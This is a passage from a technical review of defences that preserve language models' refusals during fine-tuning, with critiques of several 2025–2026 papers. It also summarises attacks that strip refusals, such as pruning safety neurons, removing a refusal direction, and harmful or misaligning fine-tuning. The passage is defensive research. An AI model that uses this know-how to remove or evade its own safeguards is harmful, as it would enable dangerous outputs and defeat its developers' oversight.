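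None of these studies tested refusals or changed any weights. Compensation happens within a single run of the network and helps keep the behavior when a component fails, whereas rerouting happens through training and changes the behavior even though the chosen components are intact. Strong backups for refusals would have made them harder to remove, yet pruning 2.4 percent of Llama-2-chat's weights was enough to remove them. The ablation studies therefore show at most that networks can have more than one route to an output, which makes rerouting plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

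### What fails during harmless fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues looked more directly at how a model stops refusing. They converted the activations after each layer into word scores, as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer. In the safety-trained model, the refusal words scored higher in the late layers. After the model had trained on 100 harmless examples, the refusal score still rose through the network, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

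This resembles the second kind of rerouting, and it happened with no weights frozen. If the refusal signal mostly survives ordinary fine-tuning, freezing the weights that produce it protects a part of the network that wasn't failing.

The refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate to zero. Starting each response with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry", which changes no weights, cut attack success from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one safety-trained version of Llama and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in another. These recoveries make it unlikely that fine-tuning had erased what the models needed to refuse.

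It is less certain where in the network compliance takes over. Guo and colleagues identify the final layer as the main cause because copying its activations from the safety-trained model restored 96.9 percent of refusal's lead over compliance. But the activations after the final layer almost completely determine the first word of the response, so copying them would restore most of that lead wherever the damage had occurred. The smaller effect of copying activations at earlier layers is better evidence that late layers contribute.

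*RefusalGuard* (2026) gives an account closer to the first kind of rerouting. It reports that during fine-tuning, the internal representations behind refusals drift in direction and lose their geometric structure, while updates for the new task increasingly interfere with them. Its proposed remedy is to preserve those representations instead of freezing weights, which kept attack success rates close to those of the original models in the reported tests. The two accounts are compatible, since a refusal signal can drift and weaken but still be recognizable when a stronger compliance signal overtakes it.

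### Spreading refusals over more neurons

Another response is to make refusals depend less on a small part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) proposes a training method, ABS-Align, that forces a model to learn to refuse without its original safety neurons. A neuron here is a whole unit in a feed-forward block, with all its incoming weights.

The method first finds the neurons that respond most differently to harmful requests and to closely matched harmless ones. It freezes these neurons and switches them off in stages, starting with the most important, while training the rest of the model to prefer refusals to harmful answers. Switching them all off at once would damage the model's general ability and leave few refusals for the training to build on. By the end, all these neurons are off, so any refusals have to come from the rest of the model. The method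 then switches the neurons back on.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko trained four models this way, each on about 2,000 examples, and then tested them against three attacks. TwinBreak and NeuroStrike search for safety neurons and prune them, and the third attack removes a single direction associated with refusal from the activations. The table shows scores before and after ABS-Align, on a scale from 0 (refusals or useless answers) to 1 (detailed harmful answers).

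| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Removing a refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 |

The attacks ran a new search on each retrained model, so they weren't limited to the original safety neurons. The models also became more resistant to ordinary jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request by rewording it. Across ten kinds of rewording, the average attack success rate for Llama-3-8B fell from 48 to 18 percent. None of the four models refused more than 4 percent of harmless prompts containing alarming words such as "kill", although the training data included similar prompts from the same benchmark.

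These results are also some of the best evidence that training can route a behavior around a fixed set of neurons. The original safety neurons were frozen and eventually silent, but training on about 2,000 examples was enough to make other parts of the network take over refusing. Training rebuilt refusals here, but fine-tuning could similarly remove them while those neurons stay frozen.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude adversarial fine-tuning from the threats their method addresses. Spreading refusals out makes them harder to delete, but it doesn't stop a parallel path from outweighing them. In the earlier example, ten units that each add 0.4 to the refusal score contribute only 4 in total, which is still less than a compliance score of 6. Freezing the weights behind refusals that are more spread out would probably also require freezing more of the network, leaving less of it free to learn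 the new task.

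## Searching for a safety subspace in language models

Freezing individual weights may do little to preserve refusals, because refusals could depend on directions in weight space, each of which combines small changes to many weights. Many defenses assume that refusals and other safety behavior depend on a small set of such directions, called a safety subspace. Fine-tuning that doesn't move the weights along these directions should then leave refusals intact. The subspace must also be specific to safety, because if mathematics or programming depended on the same directions, blocking changes along them would block useful learning too.

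### Where to look for the directions

One approach compares the weights of a base model, trained only to predict text, with those of an aligned version, trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers often publish both. For each weight matrix, the difference V = W_aligned − W_base is the change from the further training, and its top singular directions are those in which the weights changed most.

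SafeLoRA, a method from 2024, uses this difference to correct a LoRA update after fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. SafeLoRA multiplies each update by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries, and replaces the original update with the result wherever the two point in sufficiently different directions. This isn't strictly a projection, because it can rescale the update. If V has singular values 2 and 1, for example, the formula multiplies the update by 1.79 along the first direction and by 0.45 along the second. AsFT, from 2025, uses the same difference during training to penalize updates in directions that it classes as harmful.

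A second source is the gradient of the loss on example refusals. It gives the weight change that would weaken those refusals fastest from the current weights, and the trainer can recompute it as the weights change. A third source is the set of activations that harmful prompts produce at each layer, which the trainer can protect as Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) does.

The three sources can disagree. Suppose alignment training moved two weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). A later move to (1, 5) is orthogonal to that change but could still destroy the model's refusals. You could detect this danger from the gradient only if the refusal loss at (1, 0) was already sensitive to the second weight.

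### Projecting useful and harmful updates

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the weight-difference approach on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each difference matrix, they formed a matrix U whose columns were the top k singular directions on the output side. They also fine-tuned some base models only on safe answers, to get a difference that reflected safety more directly.

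Next, they fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They projected the total weight change Δ from each run onto the subspace and added the projection, UUᵀΔ, to the aligned model's weights. They measured usefulness as accuracy on school mathematics problems. To measure harmfulness, they had another language model score answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

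One control used k directions drawn at random from all the singular directions of the difference, and the other used the top k directions of a random matrix. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether a result came from the chosen directions or from keeping only part of the update.

The harmful update had no more of its energy (squared length) in the top directions than the mathematics update did, which is evidence against those directions being specific to safety. For both updates, the share of energy grew in proportion to the number of directions kept, and random subspaces captured just as much. But the top directions usually affected behavior more than the random ones. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions, with both random controls in one column.

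| Model and measure | Aligned model | Top quarter | Random quarters | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics accuracy | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harm score | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11, 3.05 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics accuracy | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Llama-2-7B, harm score | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91, 1.91 | 3.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.81 |
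| Qwen-2.5-7B, harm score | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44, 1.40 | 2.12 |

In the two Llama models, the top quarter of directions retained 35 to 40 percent of the gain in accuracy and about the same share of the rise in harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect whatever the model is learning, whether useful or harmful.

This conclusion understates how differently harm and accuracy responded in the comparison with random directions. In Llama-2-7B, random directions retained about 30 percent of the gain in accuracy but only 10 percent of the rise in harm, so choosing the top directions made much more difference to harm. The same was true of Qwen-2.5-7B, where the top directions didn't help accuracy at all. The accuracy differences are only a point or two, and nobody knows whether a step from 1 to 2 on the harm scale equals a step from 2 to 3. Still, the results are stronger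 evidence against a subspace that affects only safety than against one that affects safety somewhat more than other abilities.

### Removing the subspace from a mixed update

A practical defense has to handle training data that are mostly useful but partly harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. This reduced usefulness and harmfulness together, and worked no better than removing random directions.

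The published figures for this experiment are labeled as keeping the subspace, which is the opposite operation, so the safest comparison is the one that keeps half the directions and removes the other half. In Llama-2-7B, the full mixed update raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. With half the directions, accuracy was 0.25 and the harm score was 2.15. Random halves gave accuracies of 0.25 and 0.26 and harm scores of 2.15 and 2.09.

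Keeping half the update therefore preserved about half of the gain in accuracy and less than a third of the rise in harm, but a random half did just as well. Without the random comparison, the chosen subspace might have seemed specific to safety. The favorable trade also did not hold in Qwen-2.5-7B, where halving the update in the same way removed six of the seven points gained in accuracy but only 55 percent of the rise in harm.

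### Comparing the subspaces directly

A safety subspace might exist somewhere other than in the top directions of the alignment difference. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂, their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two random 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of about 0.1.

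Alignment training strengthens refusals and harmful fine-tuning weakens them, so a shared safety subspace should make these two updates overlap strongly. All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair at any layer of any model. The mathematics and harmful updates usually overlapped more, which could partly be because both started from the same aligned model and used similar training. But in the models trained only on safe answers, the mathematics and safety updates were the closest pair, even though they had different starting points.

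The search in activations gave a similar result. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two collections of harmful prompts through the models, then compared the main directions of the activations. The directions for mathematics sometimes overlapped more with those for one harmful collection than the directions for the two harmful collections did with each other.

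An overlap score can still easily miss a very small safety subspace. If two sets of activations each occupy 100 directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is at least 0.99, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that changing a single activation direction can switch refusals on or off in a particular model, but they argue that this doesn't establish a stable, safety-specific subspace that survives further training. Their weight-space results also held when they projected one layer at a time and when they tested a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

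### Correcting each step with a safety gradient

Several methods nevertheless report that projection preserves refusals. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that fine-tunes its model on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. At each step, their method computes the gradient g of the customer's loss and the gradient a of a safety loss on a batch drawn from 100 safety examples. If g·a is negative, lowering the customer's loss would raise the safety loss, so SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

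g′ = g − (g·a / a·a) a

The weights then move along −(g′ + a). For example, if a = (1, 0) and g = (−2, 3), adding the gradients without the projection would move the weights along (1, −3), which raises the safety loss. With the projection, g′ = (0, 3) and the weights move along (−1, −3), which lowers both losses if the step is small.

The safety loss is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's outputs and the original model's on the safety examples. SafeGrad therefore combines a weight constraint with an output constraint. When 25 percent of the data were harmful, a small Gemma model gave unsafe answers to 53.8 percent of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.2 percent after SafeGrad. The two methods had almost the same accuracy on the customer's task.

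The projection may account for only part of SafeGrad's improvement. At that level of contamination, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.05 between the two gradients, so removing the conflict shortens the customer's gradient by about a tenth of a percent. Adding the safety gradient at full strength could matter much more. With an ordinary refusal loss in place of the KL loss, SafeGrad gave 11.7 percent unsafe answers at 20 percent contamination, compared with 32.7 percent from mixing 100 safety examples into the customer's 1,000. But mixing gives the safety examples roughly a tenth of the weight of the customer's data, while SafeGrad weights the two losses equally. The main experiments don't isolate the projection's effect by testing the same safety loss at the same weight without it.

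### Leaving outputs on harmful prompts unchanged

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, protect activations instead. Their method, GuardSpace, records each layer's inputs on harmful prompts as the columns of a matrix X and finds the null space of XXᵀ. If P projects onto this null space, then PX = 0. GuardSpace multiplies the trainable LoRA matrices BA by P, so the layer's output on a recorded input is

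(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

where W′ is frozen. Training can change A and B by any amount without affecting this output. Since P is part of the layer itself, an optimizer such as Adam can't push the update back into the forbidden directions.

GuardSpace also splits each original weight matrix into parts according to how much they affect its outputs on harmful prompts. It freezes the important parts and uses the least important ones as the starting point for LoRA. Zhang and colleagues tested the two components separately by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems with 10 percent harmful data.

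| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Freezing the important parts only | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| Null-space projection only | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| Both | 3.6 | 28.0 |

Nearly all the protection came from the projection. Freezing the parts identified as important for safety helped very little on its own, much as in Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment.

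As with the earlier null-space method for image classifiers, the protection is exact only if XXᵀ has a true null space, and the activations from 520 prompts probably leave no such space. Even an exact version would preserve only the first token of the model's response to each recorded prompt, because generating later tokens involves activations that are not in X.

The results on new prompts are therefore evidence of generalization, not a consequence of the equation. The share of unsafe answers fell from 24.8 percent with 120 prompts to about 4 to 6 percent with more than 220. Zhang and colleagues built the projector for their main results from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web rather than requests for help with crimes. Protection that transfers from such text to harmful requests may well cover much ordinary language too. A projector built from harmless prompts would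 test this.

### Changing coordinates before freezing

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) returns to freezing weights, but in different coordinates. Kim, Won and colleagues take the main directions of a layer's activations on safety examples as the columns of U and rewrite the weight matrix W as W̃ = WU. Each entry of W̃ describes how one of these directions affects one output. Their method, WSR-Tune, freezes the 10 percent of entries with the largest gradients on the safety data and trains the rest. If it froze a whole column of W̃, the layer's response along the corresponding activation direction would stay fixed, as in GPM.

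The table shows the results of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless mathematics problems. Attack success is an average over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Freezing in the original coordinates | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 | 39.0 |

The change of coordinates reduced attack success by a further 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Most of the improvement came from freezing in the original coordinates, which is surprising because this achieved so little for Wei and colleagues after 100 examples. WSR-Tune worked about as well with 1 percent of the entries frozen (6.8 percent attack success) as with 10 percent. Perhaps very few entries matter, but Kim and colleagues chose learning rates separately for each method, and a lower learning rate could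 explain some of the benefit.

The results for AsFT show how much such settings matter. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model was fine-tuned on mathematics data with 10 percent harmful examples, AsFT cut unsafe answers from 56.0 to 14.4 percent and slightly raised accuracy. When Kim and colleagues tested AsFT on the same model, attack success fell to 5.3 percent, but mathematics accuracy was only 19.7 percent, less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning. AsFT may have seemed safe in the second test largely because the model learned so little.

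### Protecting general ability during safety training

Projection can also be used to protect a model's capabilities during safety training, which often reduces them. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to do this with a method called OGPSA. They compute one gradient on examples of helpful answers and another on examples of truthful ones, using up to about 200 examples for each. OGPSA then removes both gradient directions from every safety update and recomputes them every few steps.

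They prove that the projected step lowers the safety loss at least as fast as any other step of the same length that leaves the two reference losses unchanged to first order. They say this doesn't guarantee that other abilities survive. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised safety training.

| Method | Resisting harmful requests | Factual questions | Following instructions |
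|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 |
| With 10,000 general examples mixed in | 70.4 | 3.5 | 53.4 |
| With GPM | 86.7 | 1.1 | 61.9 |
| With OGPSA | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 |

OGPSA recovered most of the lost ability on these tests, with a small loss of safety. But it barely helped on a test of robustness to adversarial wording, where the score fell from 77.6 to 69.5 percent with ordinary safety training and to 69.7 percent with OGPSA.

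Two directions can hardly contain all the general abilities of a model with seven billion weights. OGPSA more likely works because it keeps finding the directions that currently matter for its reference examples. In a separate experiment with DPO, accuracy on factual questions was 3.4 percent when Sun and colleagues recomputed the directions every five steps. It was 1.5 percent when they kept the original directions throughout, about the same as the 1.6 percent with no projection. The fixed directions had evidently become outdated, like the stored gradients in OGD.

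### Do the findings conflict?

The successful defenses can work without a subspace specific to safety, as long as they block enough of the harmful change and the model can still lower its loss on the new task in some other way. That is probably easy for sentiment classification and school mathematics, but it might not be possible for a broader task that needs many of the blocked directions.

The timing of the constraint also matters. Ponkshe and colleagues projected updates after training had finished, which discards whatever the model had learned along the removed directions. SafeGrad, GuardSpace and OGPSA apply their constraints during training, so the model can learn the task through the remaining directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested different subspaces, which didn't include safety gradients, directions recomputed during training, or null spaces of activations on harmful prompts.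 Their results are evidence mainly against methods that rely on a fixed weight difference, such as SafeLoRA.

In Llama-2-7B, discarding a random half of an update removed about 70 percent of the added harm, so a lower attack success rate alone doesn't show that a method found the right directions. The main results for SafeGrad, GuardSpace and WSR-Tune don't include a comparison with an equal number of random directions. They are evidence that these constraints reduced average harm in the settings tested, but not that safety occupies the protected directions.

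Even a well-chosen subspace may not capture changes later in the network. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, studied guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems. They fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless examples and measured how far the activations moved within a subspace chosen to separate harmful from harmless prompts. WildGuard's activations moved the least, and those for harmful and harmless prompts became slightly easier to separate. But it went from refusing 7 of 20 harmful prompts to refusing 1. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to changes in how the model turned those activations into a decision. The test is small, but the result resembles rerouting, in which the safety signal is still present but no longer controls the answer.

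### Constraining outputs instead

The main alternatives to constraining the weights are adding a KL penalty on the outputs and mixing examples of safe answers into the training data. Three of the studies compared their methods with the second approach. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, except in the last two rows, which give the percentage of successful attacks.

| Study and fine-tuning data | No defense | Safety data mixed in | Proposed method |
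|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues: sentiment, 25% harmful | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 (SafeGrad) |
| Zhang and colleagues: mathematics, 20% harmful | 60.0 | 43.6 | 2.4 (GuardSpace) |
| Kim and colleagues: mathematics, Llama-2-7B | 20.8 | 13.6 | 6.9 (WSR-Tune) |
| Kim and colleagues: mathematics, Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6 | 6.7 | 2.7 (WSR-Tune) |

The proposed methods performed better in each of these comparisons, but the amount of safety data matters. In the first row, Yi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with 250 harmful ones. With only 50 harmful examples, mixing did about as well as SafeGrad (3.1 percent unsafe answers for mixing and 3.3 percent for SafeGrad).

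Kaczér and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they tried to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that Betley and colleagues produced by fine-tuning on insecure code. They trained Qwen models on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, then asked the models unrelated questions. In the first version of the study, SafeLoRA failed to prevent the misalignment, while a KL penalty and mixing in safe data each reduced it substantially.

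The revised study replaced SafeLoRA with other methods but kept the two output constraints. Without a defense, the 7-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers to 18.8 percent of the unrelated questions, averaged over the four datasets. The KL penalty reduced this to 1.6 percent, and mixing in 5 percent safe data reduced it to 2.2 percent. It fell to 1.0 percent when the safe examples were ones that an aligned model predicted much better than a misaligned model did. Penalizing changes in the model's activations had no effect at the strength Kaczér and colleagues used.

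The KL penalty could also prevent useful learning. When the new task was arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy, while the model with the KL penalty scored at most 1 percent. Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the new task's own data, where it penalizes any large change in the answers. SafeGrad applies its KL loss only to safety prompts, so the model can still change its answers to other prompts. With 10 safety prompts, it kept unsafe answers to 4.6 percent and reached 93.8 percent accuracy on the customer's task.

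## Why an update that starts orthogonal may not stay so

If a model's refusals depended on only a few weight directions (which the previous section gives reasons to doubt), updates from fine-tuning on an unrelated task would probably start almost orthogonal to them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that such fine-tuning can still be unsafe without a constraint, because the curvature of the new task's loss can turn later updates toward the sensitive directions even if the first update is orthogonal. They conclude that existing projection defenses are insufficient. However, their theorem about the drift applies to unconstrained fine-tuning but not to methods that project every step, and their prediction of how fast safety declines needs an extra assumption.

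### The reassuring calculation

Let F be the Fisher matrix for a behavior such as refusing harmful requests, computed at the original weights θ₀. Springer and colleagues define the sensitive subspace as the span of the d eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. If P projects onto this subspace and u is a random unit vector in n dimensions, the average value of ‖Pu‖² is d/n, because u's squared length of 1 spreads evenly, on average, over n perpendicular directions, d of which span the subspace. With 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, the average squared overlap is about one in 7 million. A random step of length η raises the old loss by only about η²Tr(F)/2n, where Tr(F) is the sum of F's eigenvalues.

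Real updates, though, follow the gradient of a particular loss rather than a random direction, and the new task usually relies on many of the same internal representations as the old one. Peng and colleagues found new-task updates heavily concentrated in the old task's sharpest directions. In a small Gemma model, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 between the gradients of a harmless task and a safety loss. This is close to orthogonal, but it is about 20 times the typical cosine between two random directions among a million weights, which is about 0.001.

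### Three conditions for drift

Springer and colleagues set this overlap aside and ask what happens when the first update really is almost orthogonal. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at θ₀, and H_B the Hessian of that loss. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
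2. Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so the first update hardly enters the sensitive subspace.
3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^½ P H_B g‖ ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

The vector H_B g describes how the gradient g changes as the weights move in its direction. The third condition requires part of that change to lie in the sensitive subspace. The matrix F^½, the square root of F, weights each direction by its curvature, so ½‖F^½Δ‖² equals ½ΔᵀFΔ, the second-order estimate of the damage from a weight change Δ.

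For example, suppose a network has two weights, x and y, which both start at 0. The new task's loss is −x(1 + y), and the refusal loss is ½y². At the start, the new task's gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step raises x and leaves y unchanged. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the new task's loss, so training starts to move y. Here ε = 0 and γ = 1.

### The fourth-power law

The derivation uses gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, in which the weights move at velocity −g(θ). The time t corresponds roughly to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Differentiating the velocity gives an acceleration of H_B g, so

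θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + (t²/2) H_B g + O(t³)

Now apply F^½P to both sides. By the second condition, the first term contributes at most √λ_max · εt, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. By the third, the second term contributes at least γt²/2. Even if the two point in opposite directions,

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ₀)‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − √λ_max · εt − O(t³)

The main text of *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* leaves out the factor √λ_max, but the appendix includes it.

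If the refusal loss were exactly quadratic, it would rise by at least half the square of this drift. Once the t² term dominates the drift, this minimum rise is about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Springer and colleagues suggest that this explains why safety failures can seem sudden. In the example, y = cosh t − 1, which is close to t²/2 for small t. At t = 1 the refusal loss is 0.15, while the t⁴ formula gives 0.125.

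The bound on the drift is informative only when t exceeds about 2√λ_max · ε/γ. With γ = 1, ε = 0.01 and λ_max = 1, this threshold is 0.02. For these values, the implied rise in loss, ignoring the cubic terms, is 0.000008 at t = 0.1 and 0.12 at t = 1. With the same γ and ε but λ_max = 100, the threshold is 0.2.

A thousand steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001 give t = 0.1. To raise the refusal loss by 0.1 in that time, γ would have to be about 90. We therefore can't judge from the fourth power alone whether the effect matters in practice. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the steps, so their learning rates don't translate directly into t.

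The published law also has an extra factor of λ. It states that the loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes the curvature through F^½, and the proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴. Suppose the only sensitive direction has eigenvalue λ = 100 and H_B g has length 0.1 along it. Then γ = 10 × 0.1 = 1 and the estimated loss is t⁴/8. Multiplying by λ would make the estimate 100 times too large.

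### When drift does no damage

There is a more serious problem in the step from drift to loss. The refusal loss equals ½ΔᵀFΔ only up to a remainder, which can be as large as some constant C times ‖Δ‖³. Since the weights move a distance roughly proportional to t, the argument actually gives a bound of the form

rise in loss ≥ γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³

if g has length 1. For small t, the cubic term is the larger one, and the bound stays below zero until t exceeds 8C/γ². By then, the expansion of the training path may no longer be accurate. The proof nevertheless concludes that the loss grows as t⁴ from the start.

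A second two-weight network shows that the conclusion can be false. It has the same starting point and new loss as the first, but its refusal loss is ½(1 + y − √(1 + x²))². At the start, the two networks have the same Fisher matrix, gradient and γ. Training moves the second network's weights along x = sinh t, y = cosh t − 1. On this path, 1 + y equals √(1 + x²), so the refusal loss stays at exactly zero.

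The second network drifts into its original sensitive direction just as fast as the first network does. The drift is harmless because the good weight settings lie on a curve, as they do in the a × b network, and training happens to follow it. The three conditions therefore don't guarantee damage. The fourth-power law holds if we also assume the refusal loss stays close to quadratic over the distance the weights move.

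### Projecting every step

The theorem concerns fine-tuning that is assumed to be orthogonal only at the start. If a trainer removes the component of every step that lies in a fixed subspace, then P(θ(t) − θ₀) = 0 throughout training, however large γ is, because the projection removes the acceleration described in the theorem before it can accumulate.

The table shows the refusal loss at t = 1 in the two networks, without a projection and with two kinds of projection. One kind blocks the direction that was sensitive at the start (y), and the other blocks whichever direction is sensitive at the current weights.

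| Refusal loss | No projection | Original direction blocked | Current direction blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½y² | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| ½(1 + y − √(1 + x²))² | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

In the second network, the fixed projection causes damage that unconstrained training would have avoided. It holds y at 0 while x grows, which moves the weights off the curve. The sensitive direction has rotated, but the projection still blocks the original one.

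A fixed projection can thus fail because of rotation. It can also fail because it ignores the small eigenvalues. If these add up to 0.01 and the weights move a distance of 10 outside the blocked subspace, the quadratic estimate allows the loss to rise by up to 0.5. Third, the remainder beyond the quadratic estimate can become large over long distances, even if the small eigenvalues are all zero.

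Springer and colleagues discuss rotation in an appendix, as a correction to their theorem about unconstrained training. They assume that F changes smoothly and has a clear gap between its d-th eigenvalue and the next. The rotation then reduces their bound on the drift by up to ρt², where ρ depends on how fast F changes and how wide the gap is. This correction grows as fast as the drift, although they describe such corrections as constant-factor or lower-order. The inequality is informative only if γ > 2ρ (they state the condition as γ > ρ).

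### What this means for existing defenses

The paper's abstract claims that the main existing defenses, including null-space projections, deal only with the start of fine-tuning, although the problem keeps changing during training. The paper later says, more carefully, that curvature will bend training back into sensitive regions unless the trainer keeps updating the projection. Even this goes beyond the theorem, which doesn't analyze a fixed projection applied at every step. Such a projection can fail through rotation, but the paper doesn't prove that it must.

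GuardSpace, which Springer and colleagues cite as an example of a null-space defense, constrains the update throughout training, not only at the first step. Zhang and colleagues compute its projector once, but the constraint lasts because they build the projector into each adapted layer. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise computes a projection matrix once, from the original model's activations on harmful prompts, and applies it to every weight update.

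With projections based on activations, as with GPM, the outputs on recorded inputs would stay the same whatever path training took if every layer met the constraint exactly and nothing else in the network changed. The curvature of the new loss may therefore not be the main weakness of these methods. In practice, behavior can still change because the null spaces are approximate and the prompts cover only some inputs.

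Other defenses already update their constraints. SafeGrad (Yi et al., August 2025), published six months before Springer and colleagues' paper, recomputes the safety gradient at every step. In plain gradient descent, a step orthogonal to the current safety gradient changes the safety loss only in proportion to the square of the learning rate. Over a fixed training time, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so the total change shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. A first-order constraint can therefore limit the change that curvature causes without measuring curvature, if the trainer recomputes the constraint often enough and takes short steps.

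That argument covers only the average loss whose gradient the trainer computes, so some prompts can get worse while others improve. SafeGrad also has no safety gradient to project against at the start, because its safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model, which has zero gradient at the original weights. The gradient appears only after the outputs have begun to change, and SafeGrad then uses it both to block conflicting updates and to pull the model back toward its original outputs.

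### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Another language model then scored their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
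| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Instructions chosen by gradient matching | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

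In these tests, fine-tuning on harmless data often, but not always, increased harmfulness. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning did, but the Llama model's harmfulness score was 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, about the same as before. The same mathematics problems raised the Qwen model's score to 3.63.

To test the first condition, they computed safety gradients on 100 examples of safe answers, compressed them to 4,096 dimensions with a random projection, and examined the eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix. The eigenvalues fell off steeply in every type of weight matrix. Part of this was unavoidable, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. The steep decline among those 100 is more informative, but it may not be specific to safety. Guo and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue made up 49 percent of the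 sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27 percent for science questions. They estimated an effective rank of 8 for refusals and 11 for science.

Next, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from each model's total weight change. The score is twice the second-order estimate of the damage. In full fine-tuning, the financial and medical advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and the harmless datasets scored much lower. But the instructions chosen by gradient matching showed no clearer overlap than the harmless datasets, although they raised the Llama model's harm score to 3.70. The overlap score also seems better at separating kinds of data than at predicting harm, since full fine-tuning on mathematics made the Qwen model almost as harmful as the financial advice did.

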